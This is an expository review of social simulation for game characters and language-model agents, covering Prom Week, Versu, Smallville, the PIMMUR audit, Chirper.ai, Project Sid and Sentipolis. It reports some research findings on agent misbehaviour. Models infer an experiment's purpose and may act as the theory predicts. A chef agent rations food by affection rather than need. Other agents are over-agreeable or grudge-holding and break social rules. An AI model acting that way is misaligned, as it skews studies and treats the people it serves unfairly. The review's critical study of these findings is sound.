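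They also argue that players chose deliberately, because they used only 11 of at least 100 possible opening moves. This comparison is not quite fair, because the 11 are types of move, such as "confide in", regardless of who was involved, while the 100 include the same type once for each pair of characters. The game has only 39 types.

None of this shows whether players found the characters believable, a question that McCoy and colleagues left for later work. The reviewer in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Impressions* liked the game but was sometimes uncomfortable with the scheming it required, which at least suggests that the characters were real enough to feel sorry for. Bernstein (2015), in *Two Boyfriends*, reports and agrees with the scholar Janet Murray's complaint that the characters are "under-dramatized and over-specified". In his example, Monica turns Zack down by telling him that she should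 only be seen dating popular people. Real teenagers may well think this, but few would say it so plainly, and the line is close to a first-person statement of one of the game's rules.

There is even less evidence on Versu. Evans and Short ran no controlled experiments and cite only favourable reviews and app-store ratings. The publisher released *A Family Supper*, a Versu story set at the Quinns' dinner table, and withdrew it a year later, in February 2014.

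### Easy to trace, slow to write

The main strength of these systems is that anyone with access to the rules can find out why a character did something. If Nina turns Leo down when the writer wanted her to accept, the writer can list the rules that applied, find the weight that decided the outcome and change it. Versu's inspection tool shows the score of every action and the reasons for it. Versu is also deterministic, so its writers can replay a faulty scene exactly.

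Such a trace explains the program's choice, but it isn't evidence that people choose the same way. McCoy and colleagues wanted to reproduce the exaggerated manners of high-school films rather than real social life.

Most of the effort goes into writing. Prom Week has more than 5,000 weighted rules and six thousand lines of dialogue, according to *Quantum Authoring for "Prom Week"* (2012), a talk by its writers. With that many rules, some will overlap or contradict each other, so CiF groups them by a shared condition, such as having a crush on someone, to let a writer look at them together. Exceptions still need their own rules. For example, feeling superior to someone generally makes a character less inclined to befriend them, but more inclined to give them advice.

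Versu has more than 1,000 actions and over 300 desires. Evans and Short found it difficult and tedious to adjust the desires so that the right action ranked highest, since each action competes with those from every other practice under way. A 20-minute story took one to two months to write. They later built a tool that lets writers use a format similar to a play script, which cut the time to less than a week.

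Faster writing doesn't help with situations that the writers failed to foresee. When the guests in Versu's murder mystery find the body, the jokes and flirtations ought to stop. Evans and Short let one practice block the actions of all the others, but this would also stop a guest from weeping for the victim. They wanted something like a public mood of shock that would allow grief but not jokes, and did not know how to build it.

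Both systems also handle secrets poorly. In CiF, every character learns of every event at once, so Leo can't see Nina without Omar knowing. Mismanor, a later prototype that uses CiF, avoids this by marking pieces of information with entries such as "known by Violet". Versu can give characters different beliefs about particular questions, such as whether the house has a ghost, but it can't represent beliefs about beliefs, such as Mr Quinn's belief that Lucy suspects Mrs Quinn.

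### Rules that decide, language models that talk

Two members of the Prom Week team have since used a language model to write dialogue. *Slice of Life* (Treanor, Samuel and Nelson, 2025) describes a game set in a pizzeria, with fewer than 200 weighted rules. One rule lowers a character's inclination to be rude by 3 points if the other person is a family member. Another raises it by 2 points if the character is an employee on a break and a customer comes over to talk.

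The rules choose each action and its intent, which is to be kind, be rude, flirt or impress. The program then writes out the relevant facts in plain English, including past conversations and the rules that led to the choice. The language model turns these facts into a line of dialogue, which has no effect on the simulation.

Treanor and colleagues adopted this method because hand-written dialogue had not worked. The same action can follow many different conversations, and writing a separate line for each was too much work. Using one general line for all of them was manageable, but it hid the details that players were supposed to reason about.

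A small test ran the same five-line conversation through Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, with three different prompts. The rules had Claire rudely brush Simon off twice. When the prompt contained little more than the topic and the previous lines, the model had her say it was good to see him. When the program added her intent, her reasons and the two characters' history, she told him to drop the fake niceties and leave her alone. A third prompt, with extra instructions about style, also made her rude, but the model made up details about a Tuesday and fine weather.

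One conversation per prompt is weak evidence of the quality of the writing, and a formal evaluation was still in preparation. But the test illustrates that a stored intent can be missing from the dialogue if the program leaves it out of the prompt.

The invented Tuesday is harmless, but the language model could also invent a promise that the rules don't take into account. Claire might agree to meet Simon on Friday, for example, and never turn up. Mistakes can also carry over from one conversation to the next, because the model writes the summaries of past conversations that go into later prompts. In one summary in Treanor and colleagues' sample prompt, Edward challenges Simon to a game of Donkey Kong and Keith accepts.

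Language models could also help write the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called IF:CARGO, in which players state rules in ordinary language. A language model translates them into a restricted set of commands, which the game checks before running them. The same method might make social rules quicker to write while keeping them readable, although a rule can pass a technical check and still make characters behave absurdly.

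*LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner* (2025) proposes the opposite division of labour from *Slice of Life*. The language model picks a goal based on the state of the world, and a conventional planning program finds the actions that achieve it. Writers no longer have to specify every scenario in advance, but if a character picks a strange goal, they can't consult a list of weights to find out why. The same is true of Smallville, a simulated town that stores its inhabitants' relationships as written memories.

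## Smallville: relationships kept as written memories

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town whose 25 inhabitants each have a list of memories in plain English. No trust scores or hand-written social rules govern how they treat each other. Whenever an inhabitant has to act or speak, the program puts a selection of these memories into a prompt for a language model, and the model's output determines what the inhabitant does or says. Many later simulations use the same components, and *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the rapid growth of the field to this work. Smallville ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have surpassed, so current models may no longer make some of the mistakes described below.

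### From a paragraph to a memory stream

A designer creates a character by writing one paragraph. In John Lin's paragraph, he runs a pharmacy, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and knows of Tamara Taylor but hasn't met her. The program splits the paragraph at the semicolons and stores each piece as a separate memory, so roles, family ties and opinions of other people are all in one list, in the same format.

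As the simulation runs, the program adds whatever the agent perceives to a list that Park and colleagues call the memory stream. An entry might record an empty refrigerator or a conversation about a party. Each entry has a text, its creation time and the time the agent last retrieved it.

Every agent has its own stream, so relationships are directed, as in the two records for A and B. The streams can contradict each other. In one sample conversation, John tells a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. In another, Tom says he doesn't like Sam. The two conversations may come from different runs, but both could happen in the same run because nothing in the design compares John's memories with Tom's.

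### Which memories reach the prompt

A stream soon holds more than the prompt has room for. The program therefore scores every memory against a query, which is a short text about the current situation. The score has three parts:

- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the memory is created. It gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking one's crush out.
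- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the query. The program converts both texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

It then rescales each part so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds the three:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \frac{x_k - \min_k}{\max_k - \min_k}, \qquad k \in \{\text{recency, importance, relevance}\}$$

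The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full.

Suppose that Sam sees Latoya Williams taking photographs in the park. For simplicity, his memory stream holds only three memories, all of her, and the prompt has room for one. In Smallville, Sam met Latoya in the park and later asked about her photography project, but the other two memories and all the numbers are invented. Each cell gives the original value and then the rescaled one.

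| Sam's memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latoya walked past the pharmacy | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.78 → 0 | 1.00 |
| Latoya is taking photos for a project | 24 | 0.887 → 0.48 | 4 → 0.43 | 0.86 → 1 | **1.91** |
| Latoya's father is in hospital | 48 | 0.786 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

The photography memory scores highest, so Sam asks how the project is going. If Latoya were crying on a bench instead, the query would change, and the relevance values might be 0.80, 0.78 and 0.88. The scores would then be 1.20, 0.91 and 2.00, and Sam would ask about her father.

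The decay rate matters less than it seems to, because recency scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 however narrow their original range. Before rescaling, a memory still has a recency of 0.79 after two game days. With a much faster decay of 0.99 per hour, the photography memory's rescaled recency would be 0.45 instead of 0.48.

Retrieving a memory also makes it count as recent again, so a grudge that an agent recalls every day stays recent. The forgetting factor in the beta reputation system, by contrast, reduces the weight of old outcomes however often the agent looks at them.

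Retrieval also uses only some events, whereas the beta formula counts them all. Agent B delivered nine checks on time and one late, so its beta score is 0.83. In a memory stream, the nine punctual checks would probably get low importance ratings and the late one a higher rating. If the prompt had room for only one or two of these memories, A could judge B by the late check alone.

### Reflection

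Klaus Mueller is a student who spends hours on a research paper. When Park and colleagues asked him which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, who lives in the same dormitory. Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories, but the two only saw each other in passing. Klaus gave a better answer when he could also use reflections, a second kind of memory that states general conclusions. He then chose Maria Lopez, who is also devoted to her research.

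The program produces reflections in four steps:

1. When the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, it shows the language model the agent's 100 most recent memories and asks for three high-level questions that they could answer. One of the questions for Klaus was what the relationship between him and Maria is.
2. It uses each question as a query and retrieves the memories that score highest, including older reflections.
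3. It asks the language model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it.
4. It stores the insights in the stream, with links to that evidence.

This happened two or three times per game day. The links let a researcher trace an odd opinion back to the events behind it. But the procedure doesn't check whether the evidence supports the insight, and a wrong insight can serve as evidence for the next.

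### How memories shape plans and conversation

At the start of each day, the language model writes a plan in five to eight parts, based on a summary of the agent and of its previous day. It then divides the plan into hour-long blocks, and those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The stream also stores plans, so an agent can retrieve them together with observations and reflections.

Other people can interrupt a plan. When John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program runs two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The language model condenses the results: Eddy is John's son, he is composing a piece for a class, and he likes to walk while he thinks about music. The model uses this summary to decide that John should ask about the composition, then writes his question. The program also replans the rest of John's day. Eddy's answer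 is based on a separate summary of what he remembers about John.

Smallville has no separate store for emotions, unlike the later systems Project Sid and Sentipolis. If Eddy were angry with John, the anger would have to appear as a sentence in Eddy's memory stream, and it would affect their conversation only if the program retrieved that sentence.

### What the tests found

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two game days, with questions such as what they would give an acquaintance for a birthday. They also generated answers with parts of the agents' memory switched off, and paid crowdworkers to answer in character. A hundred people then ranked the answers by how believable they were. The researchers converted these rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a method similar to chess ratings.

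| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memories of any kind | 21.21 |

Maria's answers show the benefit of reflections. Without them, she didn't know what Wolfgang liked, although they had talked many times, but with them she suggested books or software for composing mathematical music.

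Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the top and bottom rows. These standard deviations describe the uncertainty of each rating, which shrinks as more people vote, so a gap of eight does not by itself mean a large difference in quality. The comparison with crowdworkers is also an undemanding test because they were not writers or actors, and Park and colleagues present it only as a check of basic competence.

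All the weakened versions answered from memories that the full system had collected. Park and colleagues argue that this understates the differences, because a weaker agent would have gathered poorer memories during the two days. The shared memories also limit the ablations to evidence about interviews, so we can't tell from them whether Klaus and Maria would have become close in a town without reflection.

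For the town as a whole, the measurements were these:

- **News.** At the start, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella Rodriguez knew about the Valentine's Day party she was planning at her café. Two days later, 8 of the 25 agents (32%) knew about Sam and 13 (52%) about the party. In each case, Park and colleagues found the conversation in which the agent had heard the news.
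- **Acquaintances.** The share of pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to 222. Six of 453 answers about knowing another agent (1.3%) were invented.
- **The party.** Of the 12 agents who had received an invitation, 5 came. Three of the others had conflicts, such as a painter who was busy with a coming show. The remaining four said they were interested, but had not planned to go.

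The acquaintance figure counts anyone an agent knows of, so it doesn't measure friendship. It is also suspiciously high, since the average agent gained almost 14 acquaintances in two days.

The four who were interested but never came show that an agent can have information in its memory and not use it when planning. Tom, by contrast, remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure that there was a party.

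The agents embellished facts more often than they invented them. Isabella correctly said that Sam was a candidate, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her this. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

I expect an agent's relationships to show most clearly in how differently it treats people, and the agents did poorly at this. Mei often greeted her own husband formally and told him it was good talking to him as always. Other agents suggested ideas for Isabella's party that didn't suit her, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and she rarely said no. Later she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that training the language model to follow instructions made the agents too polite and cooperative. If an agent is agreeable to everybody,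 its record of who is a friend can have little effect on how it behaves.

### A shorter record of each relationship

Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars in language model fees. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Affordable Generative Agents*, cut the cost with a design partly inspired by Comme il Faut, the program behind Prom Week. Each agent keeps a short summary of events for every other agent it talks to, along with an entry such as "Relationship: acquaintances, Feeling: friendly". All relationships start as "Unknown". After each conversation, the language model writes a new entry based on the old one and a summary of what the two agents said. The labels resemble those in Prom Week, except that the model can make up any label.

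In the original design, each conversation required 30 to 45 retrieved events, taking up about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt. The summary takes about 100. Total token use fell to 31% of the original in a town of three agents and to 43% in the town of 25. Much of this saving came from reusing stored action sequences for routines such as getting up. The new relationship memory alone reduced token use in the three-agent town to 59% of the original.

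A short label can also be clearer than many separate events. In the original system, Klaus sometimes mistook Isabella, the café owner, for a fellow student. Yu and colleagues found that the explicit label let him tell who she was.

The summary leaves out the evidence behind it. A reflection links to the events it is based on, but "friendly" has no such links, so an agent that holds this entry about B can't work out whether B is punctual. Compression may also lead agents to attribute facts to the wrong people. In a sample interview, Klaus attributes a senior thesis on Shakespeare to Ayesha, Wolfgang and Mei, who is a professor. In the original town, the thesis was Ayesha's. One interview isn't enough to show that the summaries caused the mix-up.

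Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how human the conversations seemed. The cheaper system scored 4.01 out of 5, and the original scored 3.97. Larooij and Törnberg object to using one language model to judge the realism of another. They also point out that Yu and colleagues did not numerically compare the two systems' interview answers.

### Was the social behaviour emergent?

Park and colleagues describe the spread of news, the new relationships and the party as emergent rather than pre-programmed. This is clearly right in one sense, because Maria invited Klaus to the party without a rule of the kind used in Prom Week telling her to. But the researchers had already written that Maria had a crush on Klaus, and that Isabella wanted to give a party at a certain place and time.

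Yu and colleagues looked at this more closely in the three-agent town. Klaus and Maria both have lunch at Hobbs Cafe because their descriptions give them that habit. Isabella owns the café, and her description has her invite as many people as possible, so she is very likely to invite them both. When they ran the town repeatedly, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity, and the remaining randomness mostly changed the wording.

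The town's layout may affect the results as much as its inhabitants do. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that results often depend on who can meet whom, in what order agents act, and what they know at the start. Smallville's agents talk to those they run into, so one popular café could account for much of the gossip. Rerunning the simulation many times with the café moved, or with one agent's crush on another deleted, would show how much each matters.

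Park and colleagues report a single two-day run of the full town. Yu and colleagues ran a somewhat different system several times and found that between 4 and 12 agents heard about Sam's candidacy, and between 12 and 17 about the party. The original figure of 8 for Sam's candidacy could easily have been 4 or 12.

I think the agents filled in the details of a story whose main events were already likely. That is still an achievement, since a writer for Prom Week or Versu would have had to prepare those details by hand.

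### Believable and accurate

Believability is the right measure for game characters. But Park and colleagues also proposed using such agents to test theories about society, which requires the agents to behave as real people would.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour with language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed human, and most drew their conclusions from a single run. Even studies that used real data often didn't test the behaviour their conclusions depended on. For example, a study might show that posts in a simulated social network read like real ones, when its conclusions depend on who replies to whom.

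Larooij and Törnberg also doubt that these simulations can explain social patterns as well as older, simpler ones. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a few rules about preferred neighbours are enough to produce separate districts, and it is easy to see why. Replacing the rules with a language model makes the agents more lifelike but the result much harder to explain.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) is the largest audit so far. Its September 2026 version checks 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. For example, agents should have varied characters and a lasting memory, and researchers should not instruct them to show the behaviour under study. Of the simulations, 91.1% broke at least one requirement, and only 14 met all six.

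One requirement is that the study's purpose should stay hidden from the agents. The auditors gave each simulation's instructions to six leading models of 2026 and asked them to infer its purpose. The models guessed correctly in 65.2% of cases. In a pilot with older models the figure was 50.8%, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two samples may differ in difficulty. A model that can identify the experiment may behave as the textbook predicts, though guessing the purpose when asked is different from acting on that guess during a simulation.

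Open-ended towns like Smallville did well on this test. In 87.5% of the simulations in that category, fewer than half the models recognised the purpose, perhaps because there is no single classic experiment to recognise. The category did worst on realism because none of its simulations checked the results against evidence about real people.

The auditors also reran five published experiments, one of which concerned friends and enemies. The psychologist Fritz Heider theorized that groups of three tend toward balance, as when two friends share an enemy. The original experiment told the agents who was friends with whom and asked them to update their own relationships. Some agents cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In the new version, the agents had to work out the friendships from conversation, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. An agent whose two friends were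 enemies of each other typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

When the auditors tested the changes separately, hiding the theory lowered the share by 26 percentage points, giving the agents varied characters lowered it by 14, and requiring conversation made almost no difference. This suggests that much of the original result came from the agents' knowledge of the theory, though it doesn't establish which version is closer to human behaviour.

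At least one finding held up in the audit. In the original experiment on how networks grow, agents saw how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest. The same pattern appeared when the auditors hid these numbers and had the agents get to know each other by talking.

Results can also depend on the model. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that the same change to a simulation could greatly change the outcome with one model and do almost nothing with another. They therefore recommend testing several models before making claims about language-model agents in general. According to *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), open-ended simulations need more of this testing than simple games because they involve more design choices about memory and communication.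 In Smallville, these choices would include the decay rate, the threshold for reflection and the equal weights in the retrieval score.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a social network like X whose users are all language-model agents, is a larger and longer test than Smallville. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), people write a short description of each agent, and the platform then runs the agent without further help, using a pool of different models. Each agent has a memory of its own posts and actions, and chooses whether to post, reply, like, follow or unfollow.

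In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts written by 32,000 agents over about a year in 2023 and 2024. The agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent that posted similar things as one that didn't. They measured similarity at the moment of following, so it can't be a result of later influence.

The similarity of connected agents' posts also rose about sixfold over a year, while their posts drifted away from the agents' original descriptions. The same convergence appeared among the 4,805 agents that had no description. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but don't claim to have proved it. Agents that never interacted could also have converged, for instance if they reacted to the same trending topics or if the platform changed its models.

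Unlike the open-ended towns in the audit, this study compares its results with data on people:

| | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Follow links that are mutual | 42.8% | Similar |
| Tendency of toxic posters to link to each other | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Tendency to link to people with the same politics | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Political polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 |

In the two middle rows, 0 means that links ignore the trait and 1 means that agents link only to others who share it. The agents sorted themselves by politics and toxicity much less than people do, yet their network scored higher on polarisation. An unusual number of agents also had between 10 and 25 connections, which earlier studies of human networks attributed to bots. A simulation can therefore match people on one measure, such as mutual follows, and differ greatly from them on another.

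Hashemi and Macy also tested how well a classifier could predict an agent's opinions. Given only the agent's description, it scored 80.1 out of 100 (F1) on whether the agent was positive or negative about humans, and 64.2 on its politics. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised these scores to 83.3 and 69.2. Even this small gain need not come from influence, because agents choose neighbours who resemble them.

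## Project Sid and Sentipolis: agents that track feelings

Three later systems store agents' feelings where they are easier to find than in Smallville's long lists of memories. The agents in *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the start-up Altera, play the building game Minecraft and write summaries of the others they meet. Sentipolis represents each agent's mood as three numbers. Agent Sociodrama stores how much each agent likes each of the others.

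### One decision for speech and action

An agent in Project Sid has ten modules, including memory, speech, game skills and social awareness. They run at the same time and share one store of information, so slow planning doesn't stop the agent from reacting to danger. But because the modules work separately, they can contradict each other. In Altera's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module generates the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module, in a separate call to the language model, sends her exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. If he keeps a record of Abby's behavior, he may also note that she broke a promise, although she never decided to make one.

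Altera's remedy is a module called the cognitive controller:

1. A filter selects part of the shared information and passes it to the controller.
2. The controller makes one high-level decision, such as giving Bob the pickaxe.
3. It sends this decision to the speech and action modules.
4. Those modules turn the decision into words and moves.

If the controller decides that Abby should keep exploring, her speech module receives that decision, so she should tell Bob no. This makes a mismatch between her words and actions less likely, but the speech module can still add a promise of its own, and the action can still fail. Producing both words and moves in a single call would be simpler, but Altera expects this to stop working once an agent also has to control its gaze, face and limbs.

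The filter also lets designers decide what the controller takes into account. Altera suggests making an agent more sociable by always letting social information through.

All this is plausible, but the report's ablations remove other modules and leave the controller in place, so they can't show how often Abby would contradict herself without it.

### Tracking affection and annoyance

The social awareness module interprets how others behave toward the agent. To measure the result, Altera had a language model read the agent's summary of each person and score the feeling in it from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). These scores were for the researchers, while the agent itself worked with text.

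In the first experiment, one agent sat in a room with three characters, Lila, Noah and Ethan. Lila sent affectionate messages, then annoyed ones, then affectionate ones again. With the module, the agent's scores for her fell and then recovered, but without it they didn't follow the changes in her messages. Altera ran the experiment four times.

Lila expressed her feelings openly, and a language model can easily tell an affectionate message from an annoyed one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the module keeps an agent's impressions up to date than that it detects hidden feelings.

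In a larger test, 50 agents with different personalities spent over four hours, or 12 in-game days, on a Minecraft map. A language model rated each agent's likeability from its written description, and the researchers compared this rating with the likeability implied by other agents' summaries. The table gives the values on the fitted lines for agents that at least five others had described.

| Likeability according to the description | Average impression with social modules | Average impression without |
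|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |

Without the modules, relationships stayed closer to neutral. The lines support Altera's conclusion that the modules are necessary for good relationships to develop, but not that they are necessary for bad ones. The lines differ at the likeable end and meet at the unlikeable end, where even the least likeable possible agent gets a lukewarm 4.3. That end is uncertain, since few descriptions may have been near 0, and individual agents did dislike each other. Still, these agents seem to share some of the excessive politeness of Smallville's agents.

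Average impressions also matched agents' descriptions more closely when more observers contributed impressions. The correlation between the two was 0.65 among agents with at least one observer and 0.91 among those with at least eleven. Altera notes that gossip could explain this. Averaging could too, because it cancels out individual errors.

The module also affected roles. Altera placed 30 agents with identical personalities in a village for 20 minutes and gave them the same general goal of surviving and building an efficient community. Agents with the module settled into lasting roles such as farmer, guard and blacksmith. Agents without it kept changing roles and resembled one another more. A language model inferred the roles from the agents' goals, but they also matched what the agents did in the game, with guards building fences and farmers gathering seeds. The difference between the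 two groups suggests that an agent chooses its role partly by looking at what others are doing.

These results come from the company itself, which has since become Fundamental Research Labs. They are based on four runs of the Lila experiment, three runs of each village, and a 50-agent society whose members all influenced each other. According to Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, the company wanted to know whether such agents could eventually become obedient workers for people, so it had a commercial interest in showing that they were socially capable.

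### The chef who fed his friends

Altera also tested whether feelings affect what an agent does. A chef had to distribute a limited supply of food among four hungry characters, whose attitudes toward him ranged from affectionate to hostile. Over six runs, he gave more food to those he felt warmly about.

*Project Sid* is ambiguous about which feelings affected how the chef shared out food. Its text describes him giving food to those he thought valued him most, but its graph plots the food against his own feelings toward each character. The two can differ, since the chef may like a character who he thinks doesn't value him. The characters could also move and talk freely, so a friendly one may have received more because he stood closer or asked more often. Altera could have checked this by editing the chef's summary of Bob and leaving Bob's behaviour unchanged.

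If the chef's feelings did decide who ate, he did his job badly. Hunger was the task's criterion for who should eat, and all four characters were hungry. He would have been partial, treating some people worse than the task's rules allowed because of his relationship with them.

This chef's job is to distribute food to people in need, and that role should limit which of his feelings count, just as a nurse who dislikes a patient must still give them their medicine. If the food were his own, I think he could reasonably favor his friends. People do feed their friends first, so a game character who does the same is believable, and being nice to the cook is a reasonable norm in a small village.

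The chef's rule also has bad consequences over time. Hunger may make Bob more hostile, which would reduce his share at the next meal. Adam can eat well by flattering the chef.

*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared which divisions of resources people and language models consider fair. Both most often approved of divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. The chef's division fails this test if Bob would rather have Adam's dinner. A model could well recognise the unfairness when asked and still hand out food as the chef did.

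Both shared history and group names can produce favouritism. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When agents could give points without losing any of their own, the group names alone produced strong favouritism, and shared history added almost nothing. When agents had to give up their own points, the names mattered much less, and favouritism grew with the number of rounds the agents had spent together.

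In the same experiments, favouritism fell to about zero in all fifteen models when the researchers scripted a history in which group members treated everyone equally. A chef who had seen earlier cooks serve equal portions might do the same.

Project Sid's filter offers a more direct solution. A designer could hide the chef's opinions of people from the controller when it divides the food, but leave them available to the speech module. The chef could then be curt with Bob and still give him his bread. A fixed rule of equal portions would be safer, since a language model can pick up hostility from the conversation even if the program hides the summary.

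### An insult at two speeds

Project Sid's summaries describe other people. In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of the 25 agents in a town like Smallville a record of its own mood. They wanted to prevent what they call emotional amnesia, in which two agents argue in the morning and greet each other cheerfully at noon.

Mood in Sentipolis has three dimensions, each from -1 to 1. Pleasure is how good the agent feels, arousal is how energised it is, and dominance is how much in control it feels. Dominance helps to separate anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and agitated. A crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) stores pleasure and arousal but not dominance, along with each agent's six latest events, which cover about 15 to 20 seconds.

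A Sentipolis agent's mood changes at two speeds. After each exchange in a conversation, a language model estimates how much the exchange changed each participant's mood. This is the fast update. The slow update happens during reflection, when the language model estimates how the agent's new conclusions affect its mood. Between updates, mood fades toward neutral with a half-life of 120 minutes:

$$s(t+\Delta t) = s(t)\cdot 2^{-\Delta t/120}$$

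Suppose that B calls A's budget report sloppy at 9:00. The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is that of Fu and colleagues.

| Time | What happens to A | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9:00 | A is in a fairly good mood | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9:00 | Fast update after the insult: -0.30, +0.20, -0.10 | -0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 11:00 | The mood has halved | -0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
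| 13:00 | It has halved again | -0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 13:00 | Slow update after reflection: -0.20, +0.10, +0.15 | -0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At 13:00, A connects the insult with B's late check and concludes that B doesn't respect its work. A now feels worse than it did right after the insult, but more in control.

The prompt for A's next reply includes a short description of how A feels instead of these numbers. To produce it, the program compares the numbers with about 265,000 short podcast recordings that people have rated on the same dimensions and labelled with an emotion. It takes the labels of the three closest recordings, perhaps "anger", "anger" and "contempt". A language model then writes the description from these labels, A's personality and recent events.

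The program also stores the insult as a memory, together with its emotional effect. A's mood will have recovered by the next day, but when B asks for a favour, a search for memories of B can bring back both the remark and the feeling, so A can still hold a grudge.

There are two weaknesses in this design. First, each agent has one mood for everybody. If C asks A an innocent question at 9:05, A is just as irritable as it would be with B, and only A's memories distinguish the two. (People take their moods out on others as well, so this may be realistic.)

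The second weakness is in how the program puts moods into words. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the pharmacist John Lin worries that a new mayor might disrupt supplies and raise prices. His final mood is slightly unpleasant and quite agitated, and the nearest recordings are labelled "contempt" and "surprise". The program describes him as feeling contempt "laced with surprised optimism". Nothing in the conversation gave him a reason for optimism, but the description still goes into his prompt.

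Since this mood is stored outside the language model, a designer can read and edit it. But a model may also represent emotions internally. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Setting A's stored mood to "calm" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will process B's next message calmly.

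### Better continuity, worse manners

Fu and colleagues simulated 12 hours and had three language models score the conversations. They also ran the original Smallville design as a baseline for three of the six models they used as agents. The table shows the judges' average scores, first for the baseline and then for Sentipolis.

| Score | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional continuity (0 to 10) | 2.3 → 4.9 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 2.3 → 6.6 |
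| Empathy (0 to 10) | 5.1 → 6.3 | 5.9 → 5.6 | 5.2 → 6.7 |
| Communication (0 to 10) | 6.8 → 7.7 | 6.9 → 8.8 | 6.5 → 9.3 |
| Believability (0 to 10) | 5.4 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 7.6 | 5.0 → 8.2 |
| Social rules (-10 to 0) | 0.00 → -0.02 | 0.00 → -0.18 | -0.04 → -0.23 |

Emotional continuity improved most, as expected, since the judges' instructions for this score describe almost exactly what Sentipolis adds. The gain in believability for the two stronger models is better evidence that the mood is useful, since the instructions for that score don't mention emotion.

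Believability fell by 7% to 26% for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the judge. Fu and colleagues suspect that a weaker model treats a description of its mood as an instruction to act it out, so an irritated shopkeeper becomes furious. They describe this as a problem of smaller models, but GPT-4o-mini was the only small model with a baseline. Grok's empathy fell slightly, possibly because it focused more on its own mood than on its partner's.

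The loss in social rules looks tiny in the table, but it was larger for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model that averaged -2.0 in Sentipolis. Kimi had no baseline, but Fu and colleagues tested it with parts of the system switched off. According to their text, cutting the link between mood and memory lowered continuity by 1.7 points and improved social rules by 1.5 (the table's caption reverses the sign). For this model, the mechanism that makes agents remember an insult therefore also accounts for much of their bad behaviour.

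Fu and colleagues regard these lapses as realistic because people are sometimes rude. That is a fair defence in a simulation, but it would be a poor one for a customer-service agent that held a grudge. They also didn't compare how often the agents and real people lapse.

Twelve hours is also too short to find out whether grudges last. The researchers mapped the relationships that formed but left out negative ties, so their analysis can't show who became enemies.

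### Do the emotions resemble people's?

Linguists who rated some of the Sentipolis conversations largely agreed with the AI judges, but this shows only that the emotions looked plausible to readers. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) reports a stricter test, which compared agents' reactions with real ones on Facebook. The 537 simulated Americans and Canadians were each given a personality, moral values and an opinion on two events of 2022: the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*, which ended the constitutional right to abortion, and the launch of the 988 suicide hotline.

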